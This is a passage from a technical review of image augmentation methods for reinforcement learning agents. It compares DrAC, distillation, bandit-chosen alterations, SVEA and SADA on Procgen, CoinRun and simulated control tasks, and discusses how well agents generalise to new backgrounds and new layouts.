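In Chaser, DrAC scores below the 0.5 that a policy gets without seeing any image, so a sound objective does not guarantee that the agent will learn. Cropping may be part of the reason. When the crop leaves out an enemy, the penalty trains the agent to respond the same way whether the enemy is visible or hidden, and the agent can do this most easily by responding less to enemies.

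The distillation in the table is Ko and Ok's own method, and it addresses a weakness in consistency losses. A network that gives the same action probabilities and the same predicted return for every image makes both of DrAC's penalties zero, even though it is useless as a player. The PPO objective discourages this solution during training, but nothing discourages it if the designer applies the penalties after training.

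Ko and Ok therefore save a frozen copy of the agent, the teacher, and train the current network to match the teacher's response to the clean image. The network has to do this when it receives the clean image and also when it receives the altered one. With $x$ as the image that the network receives, define

$$D(x) = \text{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big] + \big(V_{\text{old}}(s) - V_\theta(x)\big)^2$$

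where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $V_{\text{old}}$ now belong to the teacher. The loss is $D(s) + D(f(s))$. A constant response no longer satisfies it, because the teacher responds differently to different screens.

Training on this loss can alternate with PPO or come after it. Ko and Ok trained agents on six games with plain PPO for 20 million steps, then introduced different methods with random crops. Without further PPO training, distillation did far better than DrAC's penalties. Among the methods that continued PPO training, DrAC had the largest initial drop in score.

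They also tried editing the gradients. If the penalty's gradient points partly against PPO's, their method removes the opposing part. For example, if PPO's gradient is (1, 0) and the penalty's is (−0.5, 1), the penalty's becomes (0, 1), and PPO keeps its full step. This reduced the interference, but in the late-start experiment the agents did barely better on the test than plain PPO, as if they had not learned to ignore the alteration.

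The best time to distil depends on whether the alteration helps the agent learn. In Chaser, random crops helped, and distilling throughout training worked best. When distillation was limited to the first 5 million steps, the agent gradually lost the benefit, and its responses to clean and cropped images became less alike again. In Heist, crops slowed learning slightly. Early distillation stopped helping on held-out levels as soon as it ended, while distillation over the last 5 million steps raised the held-out score quickly.

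Ko and Ok cite earlier work in which image classifiers did not forget in this way and needed only a short period of augmentation. They attribute the difference to the changing data and objective in reinforcement learning. An agent that gets further into its levels meets new scenes, and nothing trains it to ignore their colours once the penalty is gone.

Colour changes seem better suited to the end of training. With random convolution, distilling during training gave 88 per cent of PPO's training score, averaged over seven games, while distilling after training gave 98 per cent. With random crops, averaged over a partly different set of games, the figures were 125 and 91 per cent. Crops can help an agent learn even the levels it trains on, but in a game with one background, coping with other colours helps only at the test. Distilling after training added only 0.5 million steps to the usual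 25 million. It worked about as well without the value term, since a finished agent needs only its policy to play. Starting the distillation from a freshly initialised network often lowered the test score, mainly because the last batches of play are much less varied than everything the agent met in training.

### Choosing the alteration automatically

The best alteration depends on the game. Raileanu and colleagues tested eight with DrAC. Cropping gave the best held-out scores in nine of the 16 Procgen games, colour jitter in three and random convolution in two. Colour jitter worked best in Ninja and random convolution in Jumper, although the two games look alike.

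Testing every alteration separately would take eight full training runs per game. Raileanu and colleagues instead treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. Before each update $t$, their algorithm, UCB-DrAC, picks the alteration $f$ with the highest value of

$$\bar R_t(f) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_t(f)}}$$

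Here $\bar R_t(f)$ is the agent's average return after recent updates that used $f$, and $N_t(f)$ is the number of times the algorithm has picked $f$. The second term is a bonus for alterations the algorithm has rarely tried. UCB stands for upper confidence bound, the name of this rule.

Suppose that after 100 updates, cropping has 60 tries and an average return of 6.00, and colour jitter has 5 tries and an average of 5.95. With $c = 0.1$, as in the paper, the totals are 6.03 and 6.05. The algorithm tries colour jitter again, because five tries are too few to rule it out.

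UCB-DrAC averages over only the last ten tries of each alteration, whereas an ordinary bandit algorithm averages over all of them. The agent keeps improving, so old returns would make an alteration tried early in training look bad. Each choice covers 16,384 steps of play, so a run of 25 million steps contains about 1,500 choices. In Dodgeball, the algorithm settled early on cropping. In Ninja, the alterations had similar effects at first, and the algorithm took 15 million steps to settle on colour jitter.

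UCB-DrAC did about as well across Procgen as DrAC with the best alteration for each game, though simply cropping the images in every game came close. Choosing alterations at random was little better than plain PPO on average, which suggests that switching between alterations does not help much in itself.

The bandit scores alterations by the return on training levels, so one that helps only on unfamiliar graphics scores no higher than a useless one. UCB-DrAC also has to pick one of the eight alterations every time, even if all of them slow learning.

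Ko and Ok added the option of leaving the image unaltered. Their bandit chose between this, random colours and random crops, and they used distillation instead of DrAC's penalties. The bandit settled on no alteration in Heist, where the training score was 9.67 compared with 7.41 for UCB-DrAC, and on crops in Chaser, where the score was 7.49 compared with 4.60. The distillation method accounts for some of this difference, but in Heist, where the bandit mostly left the images alone, the extra option was probably what mattered.

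This option makes the blind spot worse if training stops there, because the bandit will reject any alteration that lowers training reward, even one that might be useful later. Ko and Ok therefore finish with a round of distillation on all the alterations. Training scores fell only slightly, to 9.45 and 7.23, and scores on unseen backgrounds rose in both games.

*Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of bandit to choose how many times to train on each batch of play. DrAC normally trains on each batch three times. With the bandit, it reached the same or a higher score in several Procgen games using about 69 per cent as much computation.

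### Moving targets in Q-learning

Q-learning algorithms such as DQN have no probability ratio, but altered images can disrupt them too. They train a network $Q(s,a)$ to predict the return from taking action $a$ on screen $s$. The target for this prediction is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{target}}(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next screen, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $Q_{\text{target}}$ a copy of the network that changes more slowly. The network thus learns partly from its own predictions.

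*Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) traces the instability to two causes. One is that earlier methods also altered the next screen, which made the target random. Suppose $r = 0$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the network predicts 10 for the clean next screen, but 11, 8 or 6 under three filters. The target is then 10.89, 7.92 or 5.94 instead of 9.9, although nothing in the game has changed. Errors in a target pass into the network's predictions and then into later targets.

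The other cause is that the altered images can be too hard to fit, so their errors dominate the gradient and spoil the predictions for clean images as well. Hansen and colleagues call this over-regularisation.

Their method, SVEA, computes the target from the clean next screen only. It then trains the network to predict that target from the clean and the altered versions of the current screen:

$$L = 0.5\,\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2 + 0.5\,\big(Q(f(s),a) - y\big)^2$$

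This loss is less likely than a consistency loss alone to make the network give the same output for every image, because the target includes the real reward and so varies between situations. If the algorithm also trains a separate policy, SVEA gives that policy only clean images. The policy learns to handle altered images indirectly, because it shares its image-processing layers with $Q$ and only the loss for $Q$ changes those layers.

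Hansen and colleagues compared SVEA with DrQ, the algorithm it builds on, which shifts each image by a few pixels by default. They tried six alterations on each of five simulated control tasks, and SVEA learned faster in 27 of the 30 cases. When DrQ averaged over several altered copies of each image to steady its targets, it needed about six times as long to match SVEA.

Naive augmentation can make an agent learn less well. When a simulated robot arm had to push a cube to a mark, DrQ succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts in its training environment, but only 13 per cent when random convolution altered all the images. SVEA with random convolution succeeded in 72 per cent. In an easier task, reaching for a mark, naive augmentation cut training success from 100 to 59 per cent but raised success in altered environments from 60 to 77 per cent. SVEA did better in both settings, with 100 and 89 per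 cent.

Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extend this analysis by calculating how much randomness different methods add to the targets and losses. They also add tangent prop, a penalty from computer vision that discourages the output from changing as an alteration gradually increases from zero. This suits gradual changes such as rotating the hue. Swapping the red and blue channels has no gradual version, so it would need a penalty that compares the outputs for the original and swapped images.

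### Altered images for the actor, the critic or both

SVEA alters images only for the critic, the part of the network that predicts returns. Almuzairee and colleagues found two weaknesses in this. First, the critic has its own layers after the shared ones, and these can learn to cancel out a colour change, which leaves the actor sensitive to it. Second, shifts and rotations are even harder for the actor to handle. When an image rotates, a convolutional network's feature maps rotate too, and an actor trained only on upright images was not trained on such maps.

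Their method, SADA, therefore trains the actor on altered images too. The actor picks an action based on the altered image, and the critic scores that action using the clean one. SADA trains the critic as SVEA does. The table gives average returns, out of a possible 1,000, for simulated control tasks with altered images at test time.

| Images altered in training | Rotated and shifted tests | Recoloured and video tests |
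|---|---|---|
| Selectively, for actor and critic (SADA) | 690 | 658 |
| For the actor, including the critic's scoring | 410 | 581 |
| For the critic, including its targets | 358 | 312 |
| Selectively, for the actor only | 655 | 432 |

In the second and third rows, only the named update uses altered images throughout, and the other stays selective. Altering the targets does the most harm, as Hansen and colleagues' analysis would predict. In the last row, where the critic trained without altered images, the agent kept nearly all its robustness to rotation but lost a third of its score under new colours and backgrounds. Presumably the shared layers learn to ignore colour mainly through the critic, because only the critic's loss changes them.

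The later *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* splits the features into content and style and gives the policy only the content. One loss matches the content of the altered image to that of the clean one. A second trains the network to reconstruct the clean image's features from the altered image's content and the clean image's style, and a third trains it to predict the next screen's content from the content and the action. The clean image passes through a slowly updated copy of the network that receives no gradient, which helps prevent the constant solution that Ko and Ok describe.

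With PPO, however, altering the actor's images can make training fail. In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) used PPO to further train two large robot-control models that had already learned from images, text and demonstrations. They blended random photographs into the images used for training updates, but the robots always acted on clean images. One model, π0.5, began with 79 per cent success on its training tasks. Training on unaltered images raised this to 93 per cent, and altering only the critic's images raised it to 98 per cent. Altering both the actor's and the critic's images reduced it to 1 per cent. The other model, GR00T N1.5, also failed whenever its actor received altered images.

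Grooten and Vanschoren suggest that the altered actor produces too many bad actions, so PPO clips too many of its updates. They did measure a rise in clipping. The ratio problem would also increase clipping, because the recorded probabilities came from clean images and the new ones from altered images. Almuzairee and colleagues' actor doesn't use such a ratio. It picks a new action for each altered image and learns from the critic's score, which may explain why it could train on altered images when the robot models could not.

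The benefit of altering the critic's images is less certain than the harm of altering the actor's. On tasks with changed visuals, π0.5 scored 81.7 per cent with altered critic images and 73.9 without, but each setting had only one training run. The gain came mainly from tests with new camera positions and image noise, where the unaltered version led for much of training, by up to 12 points. GR00T N1.5 gained nothing from blended photographs but improved by 10 points with small shifts. Most of each model stayed frozen, so the critic could not improve the layers that process the image and could help the actor only through better advantage estimates. Grooten and Vanschoren did not try a penalty like DrAC's, which would train the actor on altered images without putting them in the ratio.

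## Results on levels with new graphics

The most direct test of visual randomisation is to change only the graphics of levels that an agent has already mastered. An agent that relies only on the layout should score the same as before. Lee and colleagues ran the simplest version of this test, on a single level of the original CoinRun.

### One level, 26 new backgrounds

They trained each agent for 100 million steps on one fixed layout with two moving obstacles and a single blue desert background. They then tested each agent on the same layout with 26 other backgrounds, including grassland, a seabed and several views of space. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the agents reached the coin, averaged over three runs. For the new backgrounds, it also shows the standard deviation between runs.

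| Training | Training background | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 34.6 ± 4.5 |
| PPO with greyscale | 100 | 26.9 ± 13.1 |
| PPO with inversion | 95.0 | 37.5 ± 0.8 |
| PPO with coloured cutout | 100 | 41.9 ± 5.5 |
| PPO with colour jitter | 100 | 43.1 ± 1.4 |
| PPO with random convolution | 95.0 | 76.7 ± 1.3 |
| PPO with random convolution and feature matching | 100 | 78.1 ± 3.5 |

Plain PPO failed about two times in three, even though the platforms were in the same positions as in training. Random convolution more than doubled the success rate. Adding the feature-matching loss raised it by another 1.4 points, which is less than the variation between runs, so random convolution accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

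Greyscale greatly improved accuracy on the photographs of dogs and cats, but it did not help here. Its runs varied too much to conclude that it did harm. A desert shown in greyscale still has its own pattern of light and dark, and an agent trained only on that pattern can learn to rely on it.

Lee and colleagues also tried three standard remedies for overfitting: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training; a penalty on large weights; and batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values. Agents trained with these remedies scored between 25.3 and 34.1 per cent, no better than plain PPO, presumably because none of the remedies exposes the network to varied backgrounds.

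The random filters also gave some protection against deliberately misleading images. Lee and colleagues shifted every pixel of the training images very slightly, in whichever direction made the agent's preferred action less likely. Plain PPO's success rate fell from 100 to 61.5 per cent, and the random-convolution agent's fell from 100 to 88.0. The difference was smaller for agents trained on 500 levels, where plain PPO fell from 96.2 to 77.4 and the random-convolution agent from 99.6 to 84.4.

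The agent was trained and tested on the same layout, so it could succeed by following a memorised route, as long as it could tell how far along the route it was. Its success rate of 78.1 per cent therefore doesn't show that it can play CoinRun.

### Five hundred levels and half the artwork

The larger experiment trained agents on 500 levels drawn with half of the game's artwork, including 17 of the 34 backgrounds and 3 of the 6 kinds of ground, and tested them on 1,000 other levels drawn with the rest. Agents trained using random convolution with feature matching solved 58.7 per cent of the test levels, compared with 39.8 per cent for those trained using coloured cutout, again averaged over three runs. This was a clear improvement, but the same agents solved 99.6 per cent of their training levels, about 41 percentage points more.

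The split made the test harder than a random split would have. Twelve of the 17 test backgrounds come from collections of space pictures, and none of the training backgrounds do, so the agents faced a kind of scene they had not seen before as well as new examples of familiar kinds.

The test levels also had new layouts, so the 41 points combine failures caused by new graphics with failures caused by new layouts. To help separate them, Lee and colleagues included an "oracle", a PPO agent trained on the same layouts as the other agents, but drawn in the test artwork. Its failures therefore come from the new layouts or from imperfect learning, and its lead over another agent estimates how many points that agent loses because the graphics are unfamiliar. They treat the oracle's score as an upper bound, but they plot it without giving a number.

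Cobbe and colleagues' results can serve as a rough substitute. Their IMPALA agent, trained on 500 levels with all the artwork available, solved 80.3 per cent of held-out levels. On that basis, new layouts and new graphics would each account for about 20 of the 41 points. The two studies trained their agents differently, so this split could easily be off by several points.

### Procgen with a single training background

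Ko and Ok avoided this mixture by testing agents on their training levels with new backgrounds. They also report scores for an oracle trained on the test backgrounds. The table covers four platform games and three games seen from above, with 200 training levels each and random convolution as the alteration. Each score is an average over five runs.

| Game | PPO: training | PPO: new backgrounds | Lee and colleagues' method | DrAC | Distillation after training | Oracle |
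|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 12.35 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 7.13 | 8.11 | 9.78 |
| CoinRun | 9.64 | 5.48 | 5.65 | 7.54 | 7.81 | 7.11 |
| Jumper | 8.95 | 3.38 | 4.12 | 8.14 | 7.87 | 8.72 |
| Ninja | 9.75 | 3.83 | 3.36 | 6.80 | 6.85 | 7.81 |
| FruitBot | 29.78 | 10.83 | 15.19 | 19.77 | 23.57 | 29.74 |
| Heist | 9.00 | 5.18 | 5.03 | 5.47 | 8.15 | 7.21 |
| Maze | 9.75 | 6.48 | 6.60 | 6.40 | 8.92 | 8.56 |
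| Average relative to PPO on new backgrounds | | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.86 | 2.11 | 2.33 |

Distillation after training roughly doubled PPO's score on new backgrounds and came close to the oracle. Climber inflates the averages, because PPO scored so little there that even a small improvement is large in relative terms. Without Climber, distillation averages 1.78 times PPO's score and the oracle 1.90 times, so the gain is smaller but distillation still comes close to the oracle.

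The distilled agent beat the oracle in CoinRun, Heist and Maze, even though the oracle had trained on the test backgrounds, so the oracle's score is not a true upper limit. Ko and Ok found that varied backgrounds make a game harder to learn. In Heist, an agent trained with PPO on 15 backgrounds scored 6.53, while one trained on a single background and then distilled with random filters scored 8.15 on those 15. Learning the game first and dealing with its appearance later can therefore work better than training on the real range of backgrounds from the start, at least within 25 million steps.

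Lee and colleagues' own method barely improved on PPO, which is hard to reconcile with their CoinRun results. Ko and Ok's runs were a quarter as long as the single-level runs and used the newer, harder version of CoinRun, but neither difference obviously explains such a large discrepancy. DrAC also used random convolution and did far better, so the filters are not the cause. The way the altered images are used in training seems to matter as much as the choice of alteration.

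The choice of alteration still makes a large difference. With distillation after training, coloured cutout reached 1.53 times PPO's score on new backgrounds, and colour jitter reached 1.48 times. Ko and Ok report 1.13 for greyscale, but their greyscale table lists PPO's Jumper score as 6.89, while the matching tables for cutout and jitter list it as 3.30. Correcting this apparent copying error raises the greyscale figure to about 1.23. Random crops reached 0.95 times PPO's score, but on a partly different set of games. The small CoinRun test produced a similar ranking, with random convolution well ahead, cutout and jitter close together, and greyscale last.

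Chaser remained difficult. The best method on new backgrounds was distillation throughout training with both random colours and random crops. It scored 3.51, above plain PPO's 0.87 but well below its own training score.

### Training with ordinary, varied artwork

All these agents trained on one background, which makes them unusually fragile. Ko and Ok repeated the experiment in three platform games, training agents with Procgen's ordinary artwork and testing them on backgrounds from the top-down games. Plain PPO kept 81 per cent of its training score in Climber, 80 per cent in Jumper and 84 per cent in Ninja, compared with 16, 38 and 39 per cent after training on one background.

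Part of this difference may come from the test, because the top-down backgrounds may be less distracting than the platform ones. Even so, ordinary variety in the artwork seems to provide much of the benefit expected from visual randomisation.

Randomisation brought only a small extra benefit. Distillation during training raised the average score on new backgrounds by 8 per cent with random convolution and by 20 per cent with colour jitter. Jitter also raised the training score by 13 per cent, so much of its gain may come from better play overall. Distillation after training, the best method for agents trained on one background, raised the score by 7 per cent with jitter and not at all with random convolution.

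### Comparing the agent's actions on redrawn images

A score shows how much an agent lost on new graphics, but not how its behaviour changed. Raileanu and colleagues measured the change directly. They took images from training levels, replaced the background with one from another Procgen game, and compared the policy's action probabilities before and after. If $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $m$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

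$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}[p \,\|\, m] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}[q \,\|\, m]$$

It is zero when the two policies have identical action probabilities and reaches its maximum (0.69 with natural logarithms, 1 with base 2) when they never choose the same action. The table gives averages over all 16 games, along with two measures of the network's internal features.

| Agent | Policy divergence | Two-way cycle-consistency (%) | Three-way cycle-consistency (%) |
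|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.25 | 20.5 | 12.7 |
| RAD (altered images substituted) | 0.19 | 24.4 | 15.9 |
| UCB-DrAC | 0.16 | 27.7 | 17.3 |

UCB-DrAC reduced the divergence by about a third, to 0.16, which is still large. In the earlier example, recolouring lowers the probability of jumping from 50 to 10 per cent, which gives a divergence of 0.10 with natural logarithms or 0.15 with base 2. UCB-DrAC's average is higher than both.

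There is a good theoretical reason to measure divergence. Cherepanov and colleagues consider policies that choose each action from the current image alone. For a game state $s$ drawn with graphics $\xi$, they average the policy over the images $o$ that the game might show:

$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \int \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(do \mid s)$$

where $O_\xi$ is the distribution of those images. They prove that playing the redrawn game with $\pi$ gives exactly the same expected return as playing the underlying game with $\pi_\xi$. New graphics can therefore affect the score only by changing the action probabilities. If the divergence is zero in every state the agent can reach, the score can't fall.

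A divergence above zero is harder to interpret because the average gives equal weight to harmless and fatal changes of action. A change that may do no harm on open ground is fatal at the edge of a pit. Random play also has zero divergence, so the measure is informative only alongside the score.

### Cycle-consistency

Cycle-consistency tests whether the network represents the same moment of play in the same way under different graphics. It uses two recordings of the same layout with different backgrounds, and the features from the network's last hidden layer:

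1. Take a frame from the first recording and find the frame in the second whose features are closest.
2. From that frame, find the closest frame in the first recording.
3. Count the original frame as consistent if this leads back to it or to one of its immediate neighbours.

The three-way version adds a third recording and requires the path to lead back in both directions around the loop.

UCB-DrAC scores 27.7 per cent, so for almost three frames in four the matching does not lead back to the starting point. The score is far better than chance, since random matching in a recording of 300 frames would succeed about 1 per cent of the time. But it is only 7.2 points above plain PPO, and most moments of play still have no reliable counterpart when the background changes. The median across games is lower, at 24.8 per cent, and in the three-way test it is only 10.3 per cent.

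One likely reason is that UCB-DrAC can end up selecting cropping, which doesn't train the network to handle changes in colour. In the single-level CoinRun test, Lee and colleagues' random filters raised two-way consistency from 18.9 to 67.8 per cent and three-way consistency from 4.4 to 43.3 per cent. These figures show that values well above 27.7 per cent are possible, but not that their method is better, because one short level is much easier to match than levels from 16 different games.

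A constant network does badly on this measure because it gives every frame the same features. But a high value does not guarantee that the agent will act the same way. If a new background shifted every frame's features by the same amount, in a direction unrelated to the agent's progress, the closest matches would stay the same and consistency would be perfect, but the shift could still make the policy choose different actions.

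Low values can also be misleading, because when the character stands still, several frames look almost identical and the path may end a few frames from where it started. Consistency was also a poor indicator of success among the weaker methods in the CoinRun test. Batch normalisation had a consistency of 25.5 per cent, higher than that of plain PPO, but a slightly lower success rate on new backgrounds.

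### Activation maps

Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM to make activation maps, a type of saliency map. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, giving more weight to those with a stronger effect on the output. On the familiar background, the maps for both PPO and the random-convolution agent were concentrated on obstacles and the coin. On new backgrounds, PPO's map sometimes spread across the screen.

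They measured the spread with entropy. After scaling the map so that its values $\sigma_{h,w}$ add up to 1, they calculated

$$-\sum_{h,w} \sigma_{h,w} \log \sigma_{h,w}$$

PPO's entropy rose from 2.77 on the familiar background to 3.54 on new ones, while the random-convolution agent's rose only from 2.28 to 2.44. An even spread over $n$ positions has an entropy of $\log n$. With natural logarithms, PPO's increase is therefore equivalent to going from an even spread over 16 positions to one over 34, and the random-convolution agent's to going from about 10 positions to 11.

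A low-entropy map is concentrated, but it may be concentrated on the wrong thing, such as a single cloud. The map shows where the important pixels are but not which of their features the network uses, so an agent can focus on the coin and still fail to recognise it in another colour. The surest check is to recolour the object and let the agent play, as Beylier and colleagues did with the bricks in Breakout. They repeated the test every million training steps on ten agents per algorithm.

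### Recent tests in games

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that ordinary agents still depend heavily on appearance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) trained agents with the algorithms DQN, PPO and C51 on standard Atari games for 40 million frames, then tested them on altered versions. All the agents did fairly well on the original games, and their scores fell by varying amounts on the altered ones. Some alterations changed how the game behaved as well as its colours, so the drops don't measure visual dependence alone.

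Delfosse and colleagues' rebuilt Atari games include a set of replacement sprites that turns every object into a single-colour rectangle without changing the mechanics.

Cherepanov and colleagues' platform game is the most carefully controlled recent test. It contains 34 pairs of training and test settings, grouped by the visual factor that changes, such as background, lighting or character. They record the agent's return, how far it travels and whether it finishes the level.

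The extra measures matter because, under several visual changes, the agent kept moving forward but could not complete the task. An agent rewarded for progress can keep a respectable return even after it stops finishing levels.

### Recent tests in simulated robot control

Most new methods for coping with visual change are tested on simulated robot tasks, and their results may not carry over to games. These tasks are still useful for comparing visual alterations, because the experimenter can change the background without changing the physics.

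*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* compares random convolution, random overlay, and an equal mixture of the two, all with the same algorithm. These are the average returns over five runs, out of a maximum of 1,000, in Finger Spin, where the agent has to spin an object with a robotic finger.

| Alteration in training | New colours | Easy video backgrounds | Hard video backgrounds |
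|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | 973 | 605 | 227 |
| Random overlay | 882 | 866 | 464 |
| Equal mixture | 984 | 966 | 833 |

As in the earlier control experiments, random convolution worked far better for new colours than for video backgrounds. The mixture did best in all three tests and in the two other tasks where the paper makes this comparison. New backgrounds in CoinRun bring new shapes as well as new colours, which may be one reason random convolution did not restore the agent's full score there.

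The mixture helped most other algorithms too. SVEA's return on hard video backgrounds in Finger Spin rose from 335 to 650. The return of SGQN, which uses saliency maps to find the important pixels, fell from 822 to 746, so more variety does not always help. In Walker Walk, the older SGQN averaged 739 on hard video backgrounds, while the new algorithm averaged 444 even with the mixture.

Agents that plan ahead have an additional weakness. They use a learned model to predict how the network's features will change after each action, which lets them try out sequences of actions before moving. According to *VIGOR*, a new background distorts the features, and the error grows as the model feeds each prediction into the next. *VIGOR* therefore applies random overlay to half of each training batch and trains the model to predict the same future features from the overlaid images as from lightly shifted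 ones. On one set of tasks, agents trained with overlay on the whole batch reached only 48 per cent of the full method's performance.

All the agents trained on clean images and were then tested on seven kinds of visual change. On six control tasks the new method averaged 777.6, compared with 752.0 for SRM, the best of eight earlier methods. On four robot-arm tasks the averages were 131.8 and 91.8, a lead of 44 per cent. A few very good results account for much of that lead. Without the top and bottom quarters of the scores, the averages fall to 58.7 and 50.5, and their confidence intervals overlap.

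## Results on levels with new layouts

An agent that ignores colour can play a recoloured level just as it played the original. It may fail when the platforms move, because ignoring colour doesn't teach it where to jump in a new layout. Colour randomisation could still help indirectly, because an agent that can't use colours to memorise its training levels may have to learn more of the game instead.

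### Coloured rectangles on 500 CoinRun levels

Cobbe and colleagues trained IMPALA agents on 500 levels of the original CoinRun. Coloured cutout raised the agents' score on held-out levels. Batch normalisation and a penalty on large weights, which do not alter the image, also raised it.

Using all three together was only slightly better than using any one alone. Cobbe and colleagues suspect the methods address similar causes of overfitting. If so, cutout probably helped on new layouts by making memorisation harder in general, and the colours of the rectangles may not have mattered much.

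Random actions helped more than any of these. Sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one gave about the same improvement as giving PPO a larger bonus for randomness in its policy. These agents trained for 512 million steps, twice as long as those with a weight penalty, so the comparison is not quite even. Random actions plausibly help because a memorised sequence of moves stops working after one unplanned step, and the agent then has to respond to a part of the level it would otherwise have skipped.

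### Eight alterations in three Procgen games

Laskin and colleagues compared eight alterations in BigFish, StarPilot and Jumper. They trained agents on 100 or 200 easy levels for 20 million steps and tested them on the full distribution of levels, with the usual artwork. The table shows held-out scores averaged over three runs.

| Alteration | BigFish: 100 levels | BigFish: 200 | StarPilot: 100 | StarPilot: 200 | Jumper: 100 | Jumper: 200 |
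|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 1.9 | 4.3 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Greyscale | 1.5 | 2.1 | 10.6 | 20.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Colour jitter | 1.0 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 20.6 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Random convolution | 1.0 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 11.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Black cutout | 2.9 | 3.3 | 17.2 | 24.5 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Coloured cutout | 2.0 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Flip | 2.3 | 3.5 | 13.1 | 20.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
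| Rotation | 1.9 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 15.7 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Random crop | 5.4 | 6.7 | 20.3 | 24.3 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

With 200 training levels, the three alterations that recolour the whole image (greyscale, jitter and random convolution) never beat PPO by more than 0.3 points. In BigFish they cut its score by at least half. Cropping did much better in that game. In StarPilot, cropping and both kinds of cutout added about 4 points. Black rectangles worked as well as coloured ones in StarPilot at 200 levels, though not at 100.

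No method tested beat PPO in Jumper after training on 200 levels. Laskin and colleagues describe Jumper as a navigation task that makes the agent cope with different maps and that they think probably requires memory. Colour jitter gave the best Jumper score after training on 100 levels, but the difference of 0.9 points is based on only three runs.

All these agents played on clean images but trained on altered ones, and this mismatch can disrupt PPO by itself. A low score in the table may therefore be due to how the program applied the alteration as much as to the alteration itself.

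### Averages over all 16 games

Raileanu and colleagues ran a larger comparison on all of Procgen, with 200 easy levels, 25 million steps and ten runs per game. They expressed each score as a percentage of PPO's score on the same game and averaged the results, so PPO scores 100.

| Method | Training levels | Held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Random convolution with feature matching | 87.6 | 78.0 |
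| DrAC with a learned filter | 100.1 | 101.2 |
| DrAC with randomly chosen alterations | 99.5 | 103.4 |
| Substitution with the best alteration for each game | 109.1 | 131.3 |
| DrAC with cropping in every game | 112.8 | 132.7 |
| DrAC with the best alteration for each game | 119.6 | 138.1 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |

The standard deviations on held-out levels are 7 to 11 points, so the last few methods do not clearly differ. The learned filter, which has the same form as random convolution but uses weights trained to help the agent rather than drawn at random, made almost no difference on average.

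UCB-DrAC's average gain of 40 per cent over PPO overstates the improvement, because a few games with very low PPO scores dominate the average. One of them is Dodgeball, where the table of held-out scores lists 11.7 for PPO, presumably a misprint for 1.7, since the published averages match only the lower number. With that correction, BigFish, Dodgeball, Plunder and Heist account for about three quarters of UCB-DrAC's total gain. In the other twelve games, it beats PPO by an average of about 12 per cent.

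In Heist, UCB-DrAC scored 4.0, two thirds higher than PPO's 2.4. Keshari measured 3.15 for random play on held-out Heist levels, so PPO did worse than random play and UCB-DrAC did slightly better.

### Which alteration suits which game

The per-game results show a clearer pattern than the averages. This is the full list from the paper's tables, although its text credits cropping with eight games instead of nine:

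| Best alteration | Games |
|---|---|
| Cropping | BigFish, StarPilot, FruitBot, Plunder, Chaser, Dodgeball, Heist, Leaper, Maze |
| Colour jitter | Ninja, Climber, Miner |
| Random convolution | CoinRun, Jumper |
| Flip | BossFight |
| Rotation | CaveFlyer |

A colour change is best in five games, and four of them (Ninja, Climber, CoinRun and Jumper) are platform games. Cropping may be less useful in these because of the camera. In CoinRun the image is always centred on the character, so shifting it produces views that never occur in play. In a game with a fixed view, such as BigFish, a shift shows the agent familiar objects in new places on the screen, but it moves everything together, so it doesn't create a new layout.

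The gains from colour changes are also smaller than those from cropping. DrAC beats PPO by an average of 15 per cent in the five games where a colour change works best. The average is about 54 per cent in the nine games where cropping works best, again counting PPO's Dodgeball score as 1.7.

These figures have a selection problem, because Raileanu and colleagues picked the best alteration by its score on the test levels. The winner of eight noisy comparisons tends to look better than it really is. If all eight alterations were equally good and each average had a standard error of $\sigma$, the highest would on average be about $1.42\sigma$ too high. For CoinRun, taking PPO's standard deviation of 0.5 over ten runs gives

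$$1.42 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.22$$

If the reported runs were also used to pick the winner, selection could account for 0.22 points of DrAC's lead over PPO in both CoinRun and Jumper. That is most of the 0.3-point lead in CoinRun, but the lead in Jumper is 0.8 points. The leads in Ninja, Climber and Miner are between 1.1 and 1.4 points, far more than selection would produce, so colour jitter seems to help on new levels in those three games.

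UCB-DrAC avoids this problem because it chooses alterations by their return on the training levels. It did about as well as the method that chose by test score, so choosing by test score does not explain the overall gain from augmentation. It also kept most of the improvement in Ninja, Climber, Miner and Jumper. In CoinRun it scored 8.5, the same as PPO.

### Why random convolution falls below PPO

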